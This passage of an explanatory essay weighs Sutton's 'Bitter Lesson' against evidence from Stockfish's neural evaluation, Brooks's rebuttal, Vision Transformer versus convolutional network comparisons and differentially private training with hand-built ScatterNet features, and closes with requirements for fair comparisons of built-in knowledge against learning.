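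All four cases fit the claim that built-in knowledge stops being enough. They are weaker evidence that it hurts performance, since a knowledge-based program can lose just because its rival improved. Showing harm would require adding the knowledge to the winning system and finding that it performed worse. Sutton also picked the cases after the winners were known. Two of them are games, in which a program can generate as much training data as it needs, which a hospital cannot do with patient data.

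### A chess engine that kept its search

The chess engine Stockfish allows a cleaner test because its developers changed one part and kept the rest. It uses *alpha-beta search*, which looks ahead through possible moves and skips lines that cannot change the choice of move, and an evaluation function, which scores the positions the search reaches. Until 2020, that function combined chess concepts that experts had written down and tuned over many test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a small neural network that scores positions instead, trained on evaluations of millions of positions.

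The developers played the two versions against each other.

| Time per player | Processor threads | Network wins | Draws | Network losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 92.8 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89.5 |

An Elo lead of D points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a win, so a lead of 92.8 points means scoring about 63%. The network won even though it slowed the search. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new engine examined about half as many positions per second.

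The second match gave each side up to 16 times as much processor time, and the Elo gain hardly changed. But draws rose from 45% to 61% of games, which pulls any Elo difference towards zero, and the network's ratio of wins to losses rose from 2.8 to 4.8. The learned part therefore gained from more computation when measured by wins and losses, but hardly at all when measured by Elo.

By August 2023, when the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation from the code, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. The gap had grown partly because the networks improved. By version 14, they had learned from billions of positions evaluated by Stockfish and by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies much more heavily on its network. Some of the growth may also have come from neglect, since nobody had much reason to keep tuning the old function.

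The developers have since put chess knowledge back in. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, gives the network extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, drops the redundant threat inputs and adds inputs for pairs of pawns. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points, respectively, over their predecessors. Both releases contained other changes, so these figures do not measure what the new inputs contributed. But the developers test changes over thousands of games, so they would be unlikely to keep adding inputs that made the engine worse.

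The old evaluation fixed in advance how much a threatened piece should count, whereas with the new inputs this is learned in training. Sahami and colleagues' spam filter had also improved when it was given hand-picked phrases as inputs and learned how much weight to give them. Built-in knowledge seems to stay useful longer when designers use it to choose a system's inputs than when they use it to fix how much those inputs count.

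Stockfish also does well against Leela. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists Leela as runner-up to Stockfish in several events from 2022 to 2026. In the January 2026 cup, Stockfish had seven wins, 12 draws and three losses. If the engines were equal, Stockfish would do at least that well about one time in six, so its repeated wins are better evidence than any one match. The engines run on different kinds of processor, which rules out an exact comparison of their designs.

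### Does human design disappear or move?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*, where he argued that learning only moves human design to a different place. People choose the network's architecture and training procedure, collect and label the data, and design special chips to run the network. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. In his view, collecting training images to teach a network this is "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly.

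Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He cited computer architects who thought that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Pretraining compute has nevertheless kept growing fast, but part of that growth comes from buying more chips, whereas Sutton's argument relies on falling unit cost. Sutton also says little about data, and the supply of web text grows far more slowly than compute.

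One of Brooks's predictions was wrong. *Convolution*, the main operation in most image networks of the time, applies the same small filter, with the same weights, across the whole image, so the network responds to an object in the same way wherever it appears. Brooks expected that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Within two years, researchers had trained a network with very little of this structure built in, and it needed less computation than the convolutional networks they compared it with. His claim about displaced work has held up better, because that network learned from 303 million labelled images.

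Sutton can answer that the kind of human work matters, because a better learning algorithm is useful for thousands of tasks, while a rule about stop signs is useful for one. But his essay doesn't make clear which kind convolution is. Convolution is an assumption about a symmetry of space, and he lists space and symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Yet he praises modern vision networks for using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

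### What Sutton and other sceptics of scaling say now

Large language models fit half of Sutton's argument. They combine a general learning method with enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from human knowledge in the form of text. In an IBM interview, *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, Sutton stressed how AI learns. He said that more computation helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence, and that AI has to learn by trial and error.

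Richard Sutton conceded in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can always start with human knowledge and then add methods that scale, and that this is not bad in principle (quoted in *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*). His essay *The Bitter Lesson* had claimed that the two tend to conflict in practice. Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that learning by imitation complements reinforcement learning.

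Sutton repeated the essay's argument at a conference in July 2026, as 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He also presented OaK, a plan for agents that set their own subproblems and learn skills to solve them, and admitted that nobody can build it yet. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue such agents. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and the two founders call synthetic training data "a big mistake". Neither the podcast's summary nor the conference report gives measurements to support these claims.

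The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that his criticism applies only to systems that cannot evaluate what they produce. He exempts those that can, including AlphaProof, which checks its mathematics formally, and the programming agent Claude Code, which can run its code to see whether it works.

Other sceptics want a different architecture. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes a plan by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, for networks that predict a compressed description of what happens next instead of every word or pixel. He hopes they will learn a "world model", an internal picture of how actions lead to results. Sutton also wants agents to have a model of the world, but in his July talk he called it "extremely narrow" to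 treat one as a low-level physics simulator. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. These are forecasts, and controlled comparisons give a better idea of when built-in structure helps.

### Convolution against attention

Convolution makes strong assumptions. A layer that connects every pixel of a 224 by 224 single-colour image to every pixel of an equally large output would have about 2.5 billion weights. A 3 by 3 convolutional filter has nine, because it connects each output pixel only to nearby input pixels and reuses the same weights at every position.

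In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested a network that drops most of these assumptions. Their *Vision Transformer* (ViT) cuts an image into patches, often 16 pixels square, and treats each patch as a Transformer treats a word. The network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn it. The team pretrained a large and a smaller ViT on three datasets, then finetuned them on ImageNet.

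| Pretraining images | Smaller ViT (86 million weights) | Large ViT (307 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

Convolutional networks called ResNets beat the Vision Transformer (ViT) on the smallest dataset, but ViT overtook them on larger ones. A second experiment, on random subsets of the largest dataset, also showed this crossover. With 9 million images, a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed, but with 90 million or more it did better.

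The exact position of that crossover means little because Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every subset. ViT overfits more than ResNets do on the smaller subsets, and the team added no protection against this except early stopping. Tuning the hyperparameters separately for each subset would probably have let ViT overtake ResNets with fewer images.

They also compared the designs by pretraining compute, using all the available data. This comparison included hybrids that put a convolutional network in front of a Transformer. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

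| Design | Compute, small run (exaFLOPs) | ImageNet accuracy | Compute, large run (exaFLOPs) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 199 | 82.1% | 3,306 | 87.2% |
| ViT | 224 | 84.2% | 1,567 | 87.1% |
| Hybrid | 246 | 85.7% | 1,668 | 87.1% |

The hybrid comes close to providing the missing test of whether built-in knowledge does harm. Its convolutional front end added about 1.5 points in the small runs. In the large runs it stopped helping, as Sutton predicts, but it did not lower the score. Averaged over five datasets, hybrids also had a slight early advantage that later disappeared.

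ViT needed two to four times less compute than the ResNets to reach the same accuracy, and many researchers concluded that convolution scales badly. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) suspected that the baseline was too weak, because many papers had compared ViTs with the original ResNet design from 2015. They pretrained NFNet, a stronger convolutional network, on about 4 billion labelled images without changing its architecture. The table compares the largest NFNet with published ViTs. TPU-v3 and TPU-v4 are two generations of Google's AI chips.

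| Network | TPU-v4 core hours | TPU-v3 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110,000 | about 250,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | about 120,000 | 210,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | about 130,000 | 230,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | about 280,000 | over 500,000 | 90.45% |

With a good convolutional network, the gap disappears. The comparison has weaknesses, since Smith and colleagues took the ViT scores from papers that had used a slightly different dataset. The type of chip also matters. NFNet needs the fewest hours on the newer chip, for which its developers had optimised it, but more than two of the three ViTs on the older one. (The paper gives the NFNet figure for TPU-v3 as "250" hours, evidently short for 250,000.)

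Convolution also remained competitive in other results from those years. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that a modernised convolutional network matched or beat Swin, a Transformer that attends within small windows, after both were pretrained on a large dataset. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 90.88% on ImageNet, above the best ViT in the table. The LSTM, by contrast, fell further behind the Transformer as compute grew.

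### Hand-built features under privacy noise

Even a large dataset can favour hand-built features if the training procedure limits how much a network may learn from each example. *Differential privacy* is such a limit. It ensures that nobody can tell much about any one person from the trained model. For a training algorithm A, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, it requires

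Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 3, adding one person's record can make a result at most about 20 times as likely (e³ ≈ 20), apart from the tiny allowance δ. The usual training method caps the size of each example's gradient, averages the gradients and adds random noise. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the number of steps is limited too.

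Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, compared two ways of classifying the small CIFAR-10 photographs under this limit. One was a convolutional network that learned everything from the pixels. The other used ScatterNet, a fixed set of wave-shaped filters whose output changes little when an image shifts or rotates slightly. Because the filters are not trained, they reveal nothing about the private data. With ε = 3 and similar tuning for both approaches, the fully learned network reached at most 59.2% accuracy. A linear classifier on ScatterNet features averaged 67.0%, and a small network on the same features averaged 69.3%.

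The linear ScatterNet classifier's advantage over the fully learned network did not depend on finding good settings, since even its worst settings gave 59.5%, slightly more than the learned network's best. Model size did not explain the advantage either, because shrinking the learned network to about the size of the linear classifier made little difference.

Tramèr and Boneh attributed the ScatterNet classifiers' advantage to faster learning. Noise does less harm when each training step is small, because it averages out over many steps. The best learning rate with noise was about a tenth of the best rate without it. When they trained at the low rate without noise, the ScatterNet classifiers still improved much faster than the fully learned network. In private training, they had therefore learned more by the time they reached the privacy limit. The fully learned network performed better when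 there was no such limit.

Hand-built features lost their lead even under strict privacy once public images were available. Tramèr and Boneh used features from a network trained without labels on public ImageNet photographs, and fitted only a linear classifier to the private data. The classifier reached 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2, a stricter privacy limit than before. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) also found learned features more effective than ScatterNet's. ScatterNet's 2020 win was therefore a result about training without suitable public data, a condition that still matters for unusual kinds of medical image, for example.

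### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison needs equal tuning effort on both sides. Some new optimizers seemed twice as fast as AdamW because nobody had tuned AdamW properly, and ViT's advantage over convolution shrank when Smith and colleagues used a stronger convolutional network. Stockfish's 2020 gap of about 90 points is biased against learning, because a new network competed with a hand-written evaluation function that experts had tuned for years. The 2023 gap is biased the other way, because by then the function may have gone years without tuning. The 2020 gap is therefore the more cautious estimate of what learning added.

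Researchers should also specify the conditions before they see the results, including the hardware, the data each side may use and the measure of success. For example, NFNet is either the fastest or the second slowest network in its table, depending on the chip. Studies of record-breaking weather had a related problem because they chose days by their outcome, which hides false alarms.

A comparison should test each design both frozen and re-tuned for the new conditions. Dosovitskiy, Smith, Tramèr and their colleagues all fitted their systems to the task before testing them, so their results don't show which design copes better when conditions change and nobody refits it. In Stockfish's first matches with the network, the rest of the engine was still tuned for the old evaluation. The developers later tuned the whole engine to suit the network, and version 12 was about 130 Elo points stronger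 than version 11, according to Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. That gain also includes unrelated improvements, so it doesn't show how much the re-tuning added.

The comparison should also include the work of adapting each design, as Brooks argued when he asked for the total cost of a solution. The largest NFNet took about 110,000 core hours to pretrain and 1,600 to finetune on ImageNet. That is 111,600 core hours if the model is used for one task, but 2,700 per task if the pretraining is shared across 100 tasks of similar size. A hand-built system may need no pretraining but weeks of an expert's time for every new task, as the hospital's code groups would for each new record system. Which design takes fewer resources overall therefore depends on how often the task changes.

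Researchers should also declare which parts of the learned system were made by hand. The network behind the 92.7% result was self-supervised, but people chose how to alter the photographs it learned to match. In doing so, they specified which changes leave an object the same, which ScatterNet's filters also encode. People also designed the inputs to Stockfish's network, and a language model's score can come largely from rules in its scaffold.

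The last requirement is to report whole curves, because whether ScatterNet's hand-built features beat a fully learned network depends on the amount of data. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with ε = 3 and no public data, the hand-built features win by 8 to 10 points. Tramèr and Boneh then added up to 500,000 similar images, and the fully learned network overtook the hand-built features at about ten times the original amount of data. Each record in a larger dataset has less influence on the average gradient, so the same privacy budget allows more training steps or less noise. A company with millions of private photographs would therefore choose the wrong design if it saw only the result at 50,000 images, and a hospital with a few thousand scans would be misled by a result at 550,000 alone.
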